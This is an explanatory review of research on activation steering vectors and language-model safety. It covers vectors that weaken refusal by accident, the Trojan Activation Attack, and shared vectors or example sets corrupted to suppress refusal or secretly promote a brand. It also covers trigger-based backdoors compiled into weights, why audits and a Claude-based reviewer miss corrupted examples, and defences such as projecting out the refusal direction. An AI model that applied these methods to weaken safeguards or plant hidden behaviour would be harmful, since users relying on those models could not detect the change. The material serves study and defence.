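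Korznikov and colleagues also tried the "brand identity" feature in a public steering service from Goodfire, an interpretability company, using the default settings. Llama 3.1 8B complied with both harmful requests quoted in the paper, opening one answer with a disclaimer and presenting the other as fiction. The trial shows that an ordinary user could cause such a failure by accident. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because they had picked the feature for being unusually effective.

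### Steering for compliance or for JSON

Nobody steers a product with a random vector, so in *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might want to deploy, one to reduce needless refusals and one to make the model answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. They built the first by contrasting short refusals with short compliant openings for 100 harmless instructions, and the second by contrasting prompts with and without an instruction to use JSON.

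Both vectors worked as intended on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. In Gemma, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%. Xiong and colleagues then gave the steered models the 400 harmful requests of HarmBench, another standard test. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% on Llama 3, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2.

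The compliance result is less surprising, because a vector that runs from refusals to compliant openings is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The refusal direction works across many topics, so building the vector from only harmless instructions doesn't confine its effect to them. The JSON vector is better evidence of a true side effect, because its purpose is unrelated to refusal. Comparing it with a written request for JSON would be useful, since the format alone may make a model more likely to comply.

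Steering also helped attackers who could not steer the model themselves. In one automated jailbreak, a second model rewrites each harmful request using several persuasive strategies, and the attacker sees only the target's answers. This attack succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama 2, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other automated attacks also did better against steered models, but Xiong and colleagues tested them on only 50 requests. The JSON vector raised their success rates from 10% to 14% and from 20% to 26%, a difference of two and three requests respectively.

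Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the first few words of the answer. They compared the next-word probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences at the start, especially for harmful requests. Many refusals begin with "I" or "Sorry", while a JSON answer usually begins with a bracket. A vector that favours the bracket also changes what follows, so it could weaken refusal even if it is at right angles to the refusal direction. The changed opening makes refusal less likely, but the model can still write one inside the brackets.

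Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. On a two-dimensional t-SNE map of activations from a late layer, about 60% of the steered harmful requests fell on the harmless side of a dividing line. This evidence is weak because t-SNE keeps similar points together but distorts distances and directions. They had already trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the full activations, and applying it to the steered activations would be a more direct test.

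### How much does overlap with the refusal direction explain?

If a steering vector has a negative cosine similarity to the refusal direction, adding it also subtracts some of the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and nine mean-difference vectors for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness and survival instinct. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusal.

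The models received the JailbreakBench requests in three forms: unchanged, with an instruction to begin the answer with a given sentence, and with rules against the usual wording of refusals. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were largest with the last two forms, which are simple jailbreaks, and were typically below 15 points on unchanged requests.

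A trait's name didn't always indicate whether its vector would make jailbreaks more or less successful. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made them more successful, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. Vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made them less successful. The LGBTQ result is similar to Lu and Rimsky's finding that prejudice vectors made Llama 2 refuse more.

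Li and colleagues measured how much each vector changed the success rate per unit of strength, then compared this slope with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. They fitted a separate straight line for each model and form of request, so each fit uses only nine vectors. The table gives the share of the variation that cosine similarity accounts for. The last column gives the average reduction in steering's effect after they projected the refusal direction out of the vectors.

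| Model | Unchanged request | Fixed opening | No refusal wording | Reduction after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66% | 2% | 88% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 85% | 88% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 91% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84% | 88% | 91% | 19% |

With the fixed opening, cosine similarity explains at least 85% of the variation in five models and almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. Steering changed that model's success rate by only 1.4 points on average here, so there was hardly any variation to explain. The relationship is clear in the same model for the other two forms, so this exception doesn't mean that small models work differently.

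With only nine vectors, the correlations are also very uncertain. The fit for Qwen2.5-7B with the fixed opening has a correlation of −0.92, but by the usual approximation the true value could be anywhere between about −0.66 and −0.98. Still, the same pattern appears in 17 of the 18 fits, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Results on harmless requests also support it. A vector that opposed the refusal direction reduced needless refusals in the Qwen models, and one that aligned with it increased them sharply.

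The overlap explanation fits the last column of the table less well. If the refusal component caused most of the damage, removing that component should have undone most of it, but the average effect fell by only 15 to 25% in the five larger models. By contrast, *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* reports that a similar projection recovered about 82% of the gap when an attacker had aligned the vectors against refusal.

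A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction can correlate strongly with how much the vector reduces refusal, even if removing its component along that direction has little effect. Suppose each vector reduces refusal through a component along the refusal direction and another along a different direction, and the second always has four times the effect of the first. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction would then predict the total effect perfectly, but removing the first component would leave 80% of that effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect comes from other refusal directions, like those Wollschläger and colleagues found, or from later layers that recreate the component after its removal. Both explanations are plausible, and no one has yet distinguished between them.

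### Can a tiny overlap matter if the vector is long?

Random vectors are a harder case for the overlap explanation. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of

1/√d

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a random vector and the refusal direction is typically about 0.016 in size. Only about one random vector in 700 has a cosine above 0.05 or below -0.05. Korznikov and colleagues also compared the refusal direction with the sparse autoencoder features that did the most harm, and found cosine similarities near zero.

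The push along the refusal direction equals the cosine times the vector's length, so a long vector can have a sizeable effect even when the cosine is small. In the test on all 100 requests, the vectors for Llama were three quarters as long as the average residual stream. With a typical cosine of 0.016, the push was about 1.2% of the stream's length (0.75 × 0.016). Even if harmful and harmless requests were only a tenth of that length apart along the refusal direction, the push would cover about an eighth of the gap. Half of all random vectors also push towards refusal. Overlap with this one direction could change whether the model refuses a borderline request, but it hardly explains the whole result.

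Adding a long vector can also weaken refusal, because the model then rescales the stream and shrinks the part that represents the request. A vector three quarters as long as the stream and at right angles to it reduces that part to 80% of its original size. Suppose a model refuses whenever its internal signal of harm exceeds 1. At 80%, a signal of 1.1 falls to 0.88 and no longer triggers a refusal, while a signal of 2 falls to 1.6 and still does.

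Tests at different strengths partly fit this account. On one harmful request, Llama's compliance reached 18% when the random vectors were twice as long as the stream. Falcon 3 7B peaked at 3% at a moderate strength, and beyond that its text became incoherent. But drowning out can't be the whole explanation either. Random vectors of equal length shrink the request by nearly the same amount, so they should all succeed on the same borderline requests. In the tests, different vectors succeeded on different ones. The direction must therefore matter too, probably because the later layers respond differently to each vector.

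The models were still broadly capable at these strengths. With the vectors at three quarters of the stream's length, Llama lost less than one percentage point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Refusal may be more fragile than the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues also argue that their vectors barely affected general ability, but their evidence is less convincing. MMLU scores moved by up to 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5 in Llama 2, and Gemma scored 22% throughout, below the 25% expected from guessing. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, each of the four Qwen models had exactly the same score with every vector, so the steering may not have been active during that test.

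Another result suggests that the successful random vectors have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues combined several that had each worked on a single request, and the combined vector worked on many requests they hadn't used to select them. In the first version of the paper, it raised Falcon 3 7B's compliance from 5.7% to 63.4%, but the same approach did worse than ordinary random vectors in Qwen2.5-32B. The shared component, which combining the vectors would preserve, might be the familiar refusal direction, one of the other refusal directions, or something that affects how answers begin. Projecting the known refusal directions out of the random vectors and repeating the test would help to distinguish these possibilities.

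### Vectors from narrowly fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector can produce the same effect. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added the resulting vectors to the original model.

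Earlier findings differed. As Cao and colleagues recount, Dunefsky and Cohan found in 2025 that vectors optimised to produce vulnerable code also led to harmful answers to unrelated questions, while the vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel* generalised poorly between categories. Cao and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how the vector is built.

They tested six models on the harmful requests of two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The original models gave harmful and coherent answers to at most 4.3% of the requests. The table shows the rates after fine-tuning on insecure code and after steering the original model, in per cent:

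| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5 | 18.2 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.7 | 57.5 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Steering did more damage than fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate in Qwen3.5-27B. The fine-tuned models sometimes included code in answers to questions unrelated to programming, and the steered models did so less.

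For the main control, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on harmless examples of secure code and built vectors in the same way. With these vectors, the original model gave no harmful answers to the 613 requests, and all but one of its answers were coherent. Steering with a vector from a fine-tuned model therefore doesn't automatically weaken safety training. However, Cao and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors to a common length. If fine-tuning on secure code changes the activations less than fine-tuning on insecure code, its vectors are shorter, and the control received weaker steering. A random vector as long as the insecure-code vector would be a useful second control.

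The vectors, which are average differences in activations, evidently don't just transfer the behaviour of the fine-tuned models they came from. The model fine-tuned on secure code answered 9.9% of the StrongREJECT requests harmfully, but its vector had no such effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 2.2% to 0.6%, while the vector raised it to 20.5%.

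The strength of the steering may explain part of this. In the main test, Cao and colleagues multiplied the vectors by three and added them at two to four layers in a row. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the difference between the two models at one layer already includes the differences from the layers below. Adding nearly the same difference at four layers, at triple strength each time, could move the stream about twelve times as far as fine-tuning did on average, putting the steered model in a state that the fine-tuned model never reaches.

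The result also depends heavily on which layers the vector is applied to. For Qwen3.5-27B, moving a group of four layers down by one cut the rate from 33.6% to 14.4%. The main test used the group with the higher rate, on the same benchmark and at the same strength, but the rate there was 23.3%. This ten-point gap suggests how much such figures can vary. The layer comparison used the test questions themselves, so the advantage of steering over fine-tuning may also be somewhat inflated.

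It is doubtful whether these tests measure emergent misalignment. In the original work on insecure code, models gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions, such as ones about power, but could still refuse direct requests for harm. Cao and colleagues mention this distinction, but StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of direct harmful requests. Their results show that a vector from a narrow task can weaken refusal on many subjects. Testing whether it also changes the model's views or aims would require open-ended questions.

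The vectors acted only on the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer, but the model went on to write harmful text without them. This fits Xiong and colleagues' view that changing the opening of an answer changes the rest of it. The steered prompt may also contribute, because later tokens still attend to it.

### Judges, model sizes and realistic strengths

All four studies relied on automated judges, which applied different rules. Korznikov and colleagues had people check their judge and found that 94% of the answers it marked as harmful really were. Correcting for this would lower Llama's average from 4.6% to about 4.3%, so false alarms can't account for that average. The judge in the Munich study also counted an otherwise harmless answer as a jailbreak if it contained misleading information, so steering that merely makes a model less accurate could raise the study's jailbreak rate.

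Cao and colleagues counted an answer as harmful on StrongREJECT if it scored above zero, but on HEx-PHI only if it scored the maximum of five. The two columns for each model therefore can't be compared directly.

Incoherent answers make an even larger difference at high strengths. In one test on Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues added vectors at 16 layers and varied the strength. The rate of harmful, coherent answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At a strength of 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, but 40 of those were harmful, so the fall after 2.5 doesn't mean that the model had become safer. Li and colleagues exclude incoherent answers from the total and would report 63% instead of 12.8%, although such answers were rare in their own tests.

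Larger models are not clearly more resistant to this effect. Under the two simple jailbreaks, steering changed the success rate more in the larger Qwen models than in the 3-billion-parameter one. On unchanged requests, the average change was smallest in the 32-billion-parameter model, at 2.2 points, compared with 3.7 in the smallest model. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the 27-billion-parameter version on one benchmark and better on the other. The largest model in any of the four studies had 70 billion parameters, and several of the models tested, such as Llama 2, are years old. It is unknown how today's leading commercial models would respond.

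The steering strengths differ in how closely they resemble normal use. Cao and colleagues' main test is far from normal use because it exaggerates a change that fine-tuning made. Random vectors at half to three quarters of the stream's length are also large, although the trial with Goodfire's service shows that default settings can be strong enough to weaken safety training. Li and colleagues stayed within one and a half times the vectors' original length, a common range for mean-difference vectors. At those strengths, steering moved the success rate on unchanged requests up or down by an average of 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model.

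The JSON vector had the most realistic strength. Xiong and colleagues adjusted it for each activation, rather than adding a constant bias, so that the component along the vector matched its average under a written JSON instruction. This moved activations no further along the vector than a normal prompt would, but it still weakened refusal in Llama 2. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their safety tests whenever they change a vector, its strength or its layers. They also found that a vector built from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts weakened refusal less than the pure compliance vector did.

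## What access does an attacker need, and what does a vector add?

To steer a model with a vector, an attacker has to change the model's activations or get someone else to change them. An ordinary user of a closed service can't do either. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can change its activations freely, but they could also retrain it, so a vector gives them little new power. A vector adds more for an attacker who can only supply one to someone else or use a service's steering controls.

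### Five positions

The table orders attackers by how much they control. The operator is whoever controls the software that runs the model. This could be an employee or an intruder.

| Position | What the attacker controls | What a bias vector could do |
|---|---|---|
| User of a closed service | The prompt | Nothing, because the user can't add one |
| User of a service with steering controls | The prompt and the strength of the directions on offer | Weaken refusal in the user's own conversations |
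| Supplier of a vector or example set | A file that other people use with their own models | Change the answers of everyone who uses the file |
| Supplier of the model file | All the weights | Change every answer from every copy of the file |
| Operator | The weights, the software and the prompts | Change any answer, for all users or only for some |

*Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) describes an attack that alters activations. It assumes a compromised or researcher-controlled system, because standard closed services don't expose activations to remote users. Remote users can still shift activations through the wording of their prompts, as adversarial suffixes do. Their jailbreaks also tend to work better if the operator already steers the model for another purpose.

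*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) points to two other ways an attacker could influence activations. Some systems pass retrieved documents or images to the model as activations instead of tokens. Whoever controls the retrieval system can set those activations directly. A user who uploads an image controls only its pixels, so they can produce only the activations that some image would produce.

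*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* lists Goodfire's paid steering service, which offered sparse autoencoder features for two Llama models. Korznikov and colleagues tested one such feature and showed that a user could weaken refusal by accident. A deliberate attacker could search for features that weaken it more. The operator can limit the steering strength, withdraw features and screen the answers, but it is hard to know which features to withdraw because their labels don't show which ones weaken refusal.

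An attacker can supply a vector without having access to the victim's computer. The program llama.cpp, which runs open models on ordinary computers, loads a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several model families. A malicious supplier can offer a vector that has its advertised effect but also suppresses refusal.

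*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited eight steering libraries and distribution formats. None checked a digital signature or a file hash, and four could run arbitrary code while loading a file. With those four, a malicious supplier doesn't need a vector, because the code could give the supplier much the same control as the operator has.

### The Trojan Activation Attack

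Wang and Shu's *Trojan Activation Attack* (2024, first released in 2023) describes an attacker who downloads an open model, adds a steering vector and offers the result to others as a web service or a shared model. The paper assumes the attacker can't afford to fine-tune the model. Each vector is the average difference between the target model's activations and those of a model without safety training.

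On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, the attack reduced refusals from 82% to 2% in Vicuna 7B. In Llama 2 7B, it reduced them only from 76% to 48%, while an attack that adds an adversarial suffix to the prompt reduced them to 16%. When the models had to choose between two given answers, Llama 2 was less resistant than Vicuna: its refusals fell from 76% to 23%, compared with 96% to 54% for Vicuna. The format of the request therefore mattered about as much as the choice of model.

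These figures overstate the harm, because Wang and Shu counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They mention that a steered model complied with a request for a program to write spam emails, but the program was poor. They also built separate vectors to make the models untruthful, and these had a smaller effect. On TruthfulQA, the share of Llama 2's answers that were both true and informative fell from 65% to 55%.

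Wang and Shu give inconsistent figures for the time needed to compute the vector. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the time is about an hour and a half in their text but appears to be less than five minutes in their table. Both are shorter than the roughly three hours the suffix attack needs for a single prompt, and the same vector works on every request.

They also see an advantage over a hidden prompt, because a vector contains no text that a user could trick the model into repeating. This helps a dishonest operator, although a written instruction often controls a model better than a vector does.

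### Why a tailored perturbation controls more than a constant one

Fort measured how much of a model's output an attacker could dictate word for word. He chose a random prompt and a random target string of tokens, then used gradient descent to find a change to the activations of the first few prompt tokens that made the model write exactly that string. In eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, an attacker who controlled one token's activations could dictate about 24 to 128 later tokens with a 50% success rate.

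Replacing tokens in the prompt was far less effective than changing activations. In a model with 70 million parameters, Fort had to replace about eight prompt tokens to control a single output token, whereas changing one token's activations could control 24. An activation consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the attacker can set freely, while a token is one choice from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Even with 2,000 tokens of other text before the target, one token's activations still determined about eight tokens of output.

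The perturbations in these tests were input-specific, which means that Fort computed each one for a particular prompt. A bias vector has to work on prompts that nobody has seen yet. Fort measured part of this difference by making one perturbation serve several prompts at once, each with its own target. The longest string it could dictate was roughly

t = κ × a / n

where a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, n is the number of prompts, and κ is a constant for each model. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 119. One perturbed token could therefore dictate about 119 tokens for one prompt, but only about 15 for each of eight prompts. Fort didn't test more than eight. If the formula continued to hold, a perturbation shared by 1,000 prompts couldn't dictate even one token for each.

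Yet a refusal vector works on thousands of prompts. Fort's targets were random, so the perturbation had to carry separate information for each one. A refusal vector makes the same change on every prompt, and the model already has a direction for that change. A constant vector can therefore change a general tendency, such as whether the model complies, but it can't specify a different text for each prompt.

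An attacker who wants that precision has to do new work for each request. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* needs gradients from the running model to compute separate changes for each harmful request, so nobody could distribute the attack as a single vector. *Amnesia* (2026) also assumes full access to the running model, but involves no retraining.

### Steering a model towards a brand

An attacker may want to promote a brand rather than elicit harmful answers. Yan and colleagues built a steering plug-in that is advertised as strengthening refusal but also promotes a brand when users ask for shopping advice. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that mentioned Coca-Cola rose from 26.7% to 97.8%. Refusals of harmful requests also rose, as advertised, from 84% to 98%. The effect on brand mentions was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where the average share of answers that mentioned the target brand rose from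 37% to 75% across six brands.

This plug-in contains code that decides which of two vectors to add, so it is more than a bias vector. The published figures match those for Coca-Cola in Llama 3.2 3B. The unsteered model mentioned the brand in 37.8% of answers. A simpler method, adding a plain mean-difference vector, raised this to 88.9%, and the full plug-in raised it to 91.1%. The percentages fit a test with 45 questions, so the two methods differ by one answer.

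Refusals differed more, falling from 74% to 64% with the constant vector and rising to 100% with the plug-in. The constant vector promoted the brand almost as well as the plug-in, but a safety test might have revealed the drop in refusals.

### What does a vector add for someone who has the weights?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it to comply with harmful requests. How much a vector adds depends on whether, compared with fine-tuning, it takes fewer resources to produce, is smaller, is easier to move between models or is harder to detect.

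Finding a vector takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction from only 256 instructions, without any training. This would help Wang and Shu's attacker a good deal, since that attacker lacks the resources to fine-tune. But LoRA has also reduced the resources fine-tuning needs, and the saving matters less once one person has retrained a popular open model and published the result, because everyone else can download it. The saving is therefore larger for new or obscure models that nobody has yet altered.

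A vector isn't reliably stronger than fine-tuning. It usually did no better than LoRA in Sinii and colleagues' mathematics tests, but when applied at an exaggerated strength in Cao and colleagues' tests, it damaged refusal more than fine-tuning did.

Fine-tuning and adding a steering vector can also produce much the same change inside a model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA adapters at a single layer. On most tasks, what the adapters added to the activations lay almost entirely along one direction, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Constant vectors extracted from these adapters reproduced part of the effect of fine-tuning. For tasks like these, an attacker who fine-tunes a model may end up with something close to a steering vector.

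A vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 8 kilobytes, while the model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes. The vector is therefore easy to share, but so is a small LoRA adapter, which takes up a few megabytes. A vector works on exact copies of a model and sometimes on close relatives, but it won't work on a model with a different width. A written jailbreak is more portable, since an attacker can try it on any model.

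The clearest advantage of a vector is that the operator can leave the model file unchanged, as in Hashmi and colleagues' attack, and can steer one customer's answers without affecting the others. Operators can also load a LoRA adapter separately and switch it on for selected requests, so the advantage is mainly over changing the weights themselves.

A vector's lower cost and smaller size are conveniences for an attacker who already has the weights. They matter more when the attacker targets someone else's system, because people may be more willing to load a small file advertised as improving formatting than to replace their whole model.

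The documented uses of steering vectors outside research are mostly harmless. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* lists shared vectors for creative writing, for example. Neither that paper nor the studies by Wang and Shu and by Yan and colleagues report a malicious vector found outside research; the attacks they measure were created for the research. This is only weak evidence that no one has used one, since users of a steered service see only its answers.

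### A planted bias and a hidden trigger

Someone who supplies a model file can store a steering vector in it as a bias. The vector then acts on every prompt, including those a cautious user tries before relying on the model. The user can therefore detect suppressed refusal by trying a standard set of harmful requests, and can notice a promoted brand because it keeps appearing.

A user who also has the original model can find the vector directly. Suppose the original activation after some layer is h(x) for a prompt x, and the altered file adds a bias v there. Then

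[h(x) + v] − h(x) = v

for every prompt, so a single harmless sentence is enough to recover the vector. The calculation assumes that the supplier changed nothing in earlier layers.

Even changes that are only partly constant can leave readable traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes with their originals. It averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then translated them into words. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the words included "cat" and "kitty". An AI agent with these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

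Mixing ordinary training text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these traces. An attacker who fine-tunes a model could therefore hide the change better than one who adds a constant vector, because the vector remains in the difference between the original and altered models on any text.

A constant vector can still produce behaviour that varies with the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained one that they always added at the last token of the prompt. With it, Gemma chose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones when it didn't, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to change how the last token attends to earlier ones, so its effect depends on whether the trigger is among them. Ordinary tests of behaviour would miss such a backdoor, but comparing activations could still reveal the vector. The experiment added the vector at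 only one position, so it is unclear whether a bias stored in a model file, which acts at every token, could do the same.

A change to the weights can avoid both kinds of exposure. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can store a steering effect in a model's weights so that it appears almost only when the prompt contains a trigger. On other prompts, the altered model behaves much like the original, so a user who doesn't know the trigger would see little sign of the change. The weights still differ from the original, which a hash check would detect if the user had a trusted copy to compare with.

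## How can a shared steering vector be checked before use?

A hash check confirms that a file matches the copy its supplier released, but not that the copy is safe. Suppliers of steering vectors sometimes also publish the examples used to compute them. In June 2026, *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* showed that recomputing the vector from these examples and trying it on harmless prompts can both fail to reveal that the examples were corrupted. Testing the vector on harmful requests and removing its refusal component work better.

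### How people share vectors today

Users of open models mostly share vectors as files. In the program llama.cpp, they are called control vectors, and the Debian Linux manual page lists options for loading several at once and scaling them. A 2026 release extended control vector support to the remaining models, including Qwen3.5. llama.cpp also includes *cvector-generator*, an example tool for computing one's own vectors.

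New vectors continue to appear on Hugging Face. *Sparse & one-bit sentiment steering vectors for GPT-1* (Keloth, 2026), released in September 2026, provides vectors for OpenAI's 2018 model and code for reproducing the results. Some tools depend on other people's files. *Creative Writing Control Vectors Integration for ExLlamaV2* adds vector support to another program for running models. Under its instructions, users download the vectors from a different author's page, so they have to trust both authors.

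The June study still lists Goodfire's paid hosted steering service, but the company has deprecated its steering interface and API, according to a February 2026 update to its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* says that, before launch, the company removed features associated with harmful content and set up input and output filters. These measures missed harmless-sounding features that weaken refusal, such as "brand identity".

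Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for studying the inside of models, still offers steering. According to its *Steering* page, users can pick a feature from its catalogue or upload their own vector, and they see the steered and unsteered answers side by side. Its models range from GPT-2 to Llama 3.3 70B, though some may not support steering.

### An example set with a hidden purpose

The June study considers a supplier who publishes example texts, the vector computed from them and a recommended strength. The supplier has swapped some words in the examples for similar ones so that the vector also points away from refusal. The researchers tested four advertised behaviours on both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lower case and using bold text. They computed each vector from 20 pairs of texts and corrupted each example set three separate times.

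On 100 harmful requests, the corrupted vectors had average attack success rates of 20 to 55%, which were 19 to 51 percentage points higher than those of clean vectors at the same strength. The largest increase, from 4% to 55%, came from the lower-case vector for Llama, with a standard deviation of 13 points across its three versions. An answer counted as harmful only if at least two of three judge models agreed. The researchers instructed the judges to treat incoherent answers as safe, so gibberish doesn't explain the results. However, they assumed that the supplier recommends the strength that best suits the attack, so a user who chose a lower one might see a smaller effect.

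The vectors still did what the supplier advertised. The share of harmless prompts that produced the advertised behaviour changed by at most 11 percentage points, and the two largest changes were improvements. One of the eight pairs is a poor test of whether an attack would go unnoticed, because even the clean lower-case vector for Gemma worked on only 14% of harmless prompts. A user would probably have rejected that vector without suspecting an attack.

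### Why the obvious checks miss the fault

A user who has the examples can recompute the vector and compare it with the supplied one. A match proves that the supplier calculated the vector correctly from those examples, so the check would expose a supplier who published clean examples alongside an unrelated vector. It would not have exposed the fault in the June study, which was in the examples themselves, because recomputing from them would have produced the same vector. A cryptographic certificate for the calculation would miss this kind of fault too.

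Reading the examples is not much more reliable. The attack changed about 120 words or word pieces in each set of 40 texts, roughly 6% of those it could change. Many of the replacements were near-synonyms, such as "message" for "letter", though a few were odder, such as "receipt" for "recipe".

The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit the texts. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control group and none of the 320 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 corrupted ones. Eleven of those 17 came from one prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, where the attack had replaced the refrigerator with something like a bartender. The audit therefore detected strange sentences, not the direction of the vector. Rejecting a whole example set after one flag would have caught at most 17 of the 24 corrupted sets. A supplier can also run the same audit before publishing.

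Comparing the two texts in each pair might work better. In this study's clean pairs, both texts are the same prompt, except that one adds an instruction such as "write in lower case". The attack edited the two texts separately, so the prompts no longer matched, and an ordinary text comparison would show many of the changes. The researchers didn't test this. Comparing the texts also wouldn't help with pairs that differ by design, such as two answers to the same question.

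Harmless test prompts miss the fault for another reason. One can think of a corrupted vector as an advertised part plus a part that points away from refusal. On a harmless prompt, the second part has little to change because the model was going to answer anyway. The advertised part also stays nearly intact. The corrupted lower-case vector for Llama had a cosine similarity of about 0.48 to the direction away from refusal, which leaves

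√(1 − 0.48²) = 0.88

of its length at right angles to that direction. The vector's length gives little warning either, since in seven of the eight pairs the corrupted vectors were between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean ones.

### Removing the refusal direction from a vector

A user can clean a downloaded vector by projecting the refusal direction out of it, without having to find the altered words. For a vector v = (3, 4) and a refusal direction r = (0, 1), this removes (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0). The first number, which stands for the advertised behaviour in this example, is unchanged. The result is the same if r points the other way.

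Projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vector prevents the vector from pushing activations along that direction. It does not remove the direction from the activations themselves, which would stop the model refusing.

In the June study, cleaning the corrupted vectors closed an average of 82% of the gap in attack success rate between corrupted and clean vectors. If a corrupted vector had raised the rate from 4% to 55%, an average cleaning would lower it to about 13%. Cleaning lowered the rate by 9 to 51 percentage points, and in three of the eight pairs the rate fell to the clean level or below. The frequency of the advertised behaviour changed by at most 9 points.

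With one exception, the lower-case vector for Gemma, cleaning an uncorrupted vector changed attack success by at most 5 points and the advertised behaviour by at most 2. Users can therefore clean every downloaded vector of this kind without first deciding whether to trust it.

Overlap with the refusal direction is also a warning sign. The clean vectors' cosine similarities to that direction were at most 0.10 in absolute value, while the averages for the corrupted vectors were between 0.22 and 0.59. A user could reject any vector above some limit, but an attacker who knew the limit could try to stay below it. In a test of this with the lower-case vector for Llama, the attack succeeded on 5.7% of requests under a limit of 0.10, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector. Under limits of up to 0.30, the attacker regained at most 9% of the original gap.

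A limit of 0.30 would still be too loose, because in another of the eight pairs the corrupted vectors had an average similarity of 0.22 and still raised attack success by at least 19 points.

Both defences need the refusal direction, and finding it requires white-box access and a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The study removed the exact direction that the attack had targeted, whereas a real user would have to estimate it from other prompts. If the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the attacker's direction, projection would remove 0.9², or 81%, of the hidden component. An attacker could also target one of the other refusal directions. Projection helped much less against vectors that weaken refusal by accident.

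The evidence comes from two models with at most 8 billion parameters and covers only attacks on refusal. A vector that secretly promotes a brand may not overlap with the refusal direction. The user would have to suspect that behaviour before computing a direction to remove.

### When only some of the examples are bad

An example set can also contain some pairs that are simply wrong, whether by accident or because someone added them on purpose. If a share ε of the pairs is bad, the mean-difference vector becomes

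(1 − ε)v + εu

where v is the average difference for the good pairs and u the average for the bad ones. If the bad pairs contain random text, u is close to zero and the vector only gets shorter. If someone has swapped the two texts in each bad pair, u is −v and the result is (1 − 2ε)v, which shrinks twice as fast. Pairs that show a different behaviour turn the vector as well. The last column below assumes that u is as long as v and at right angles to it.

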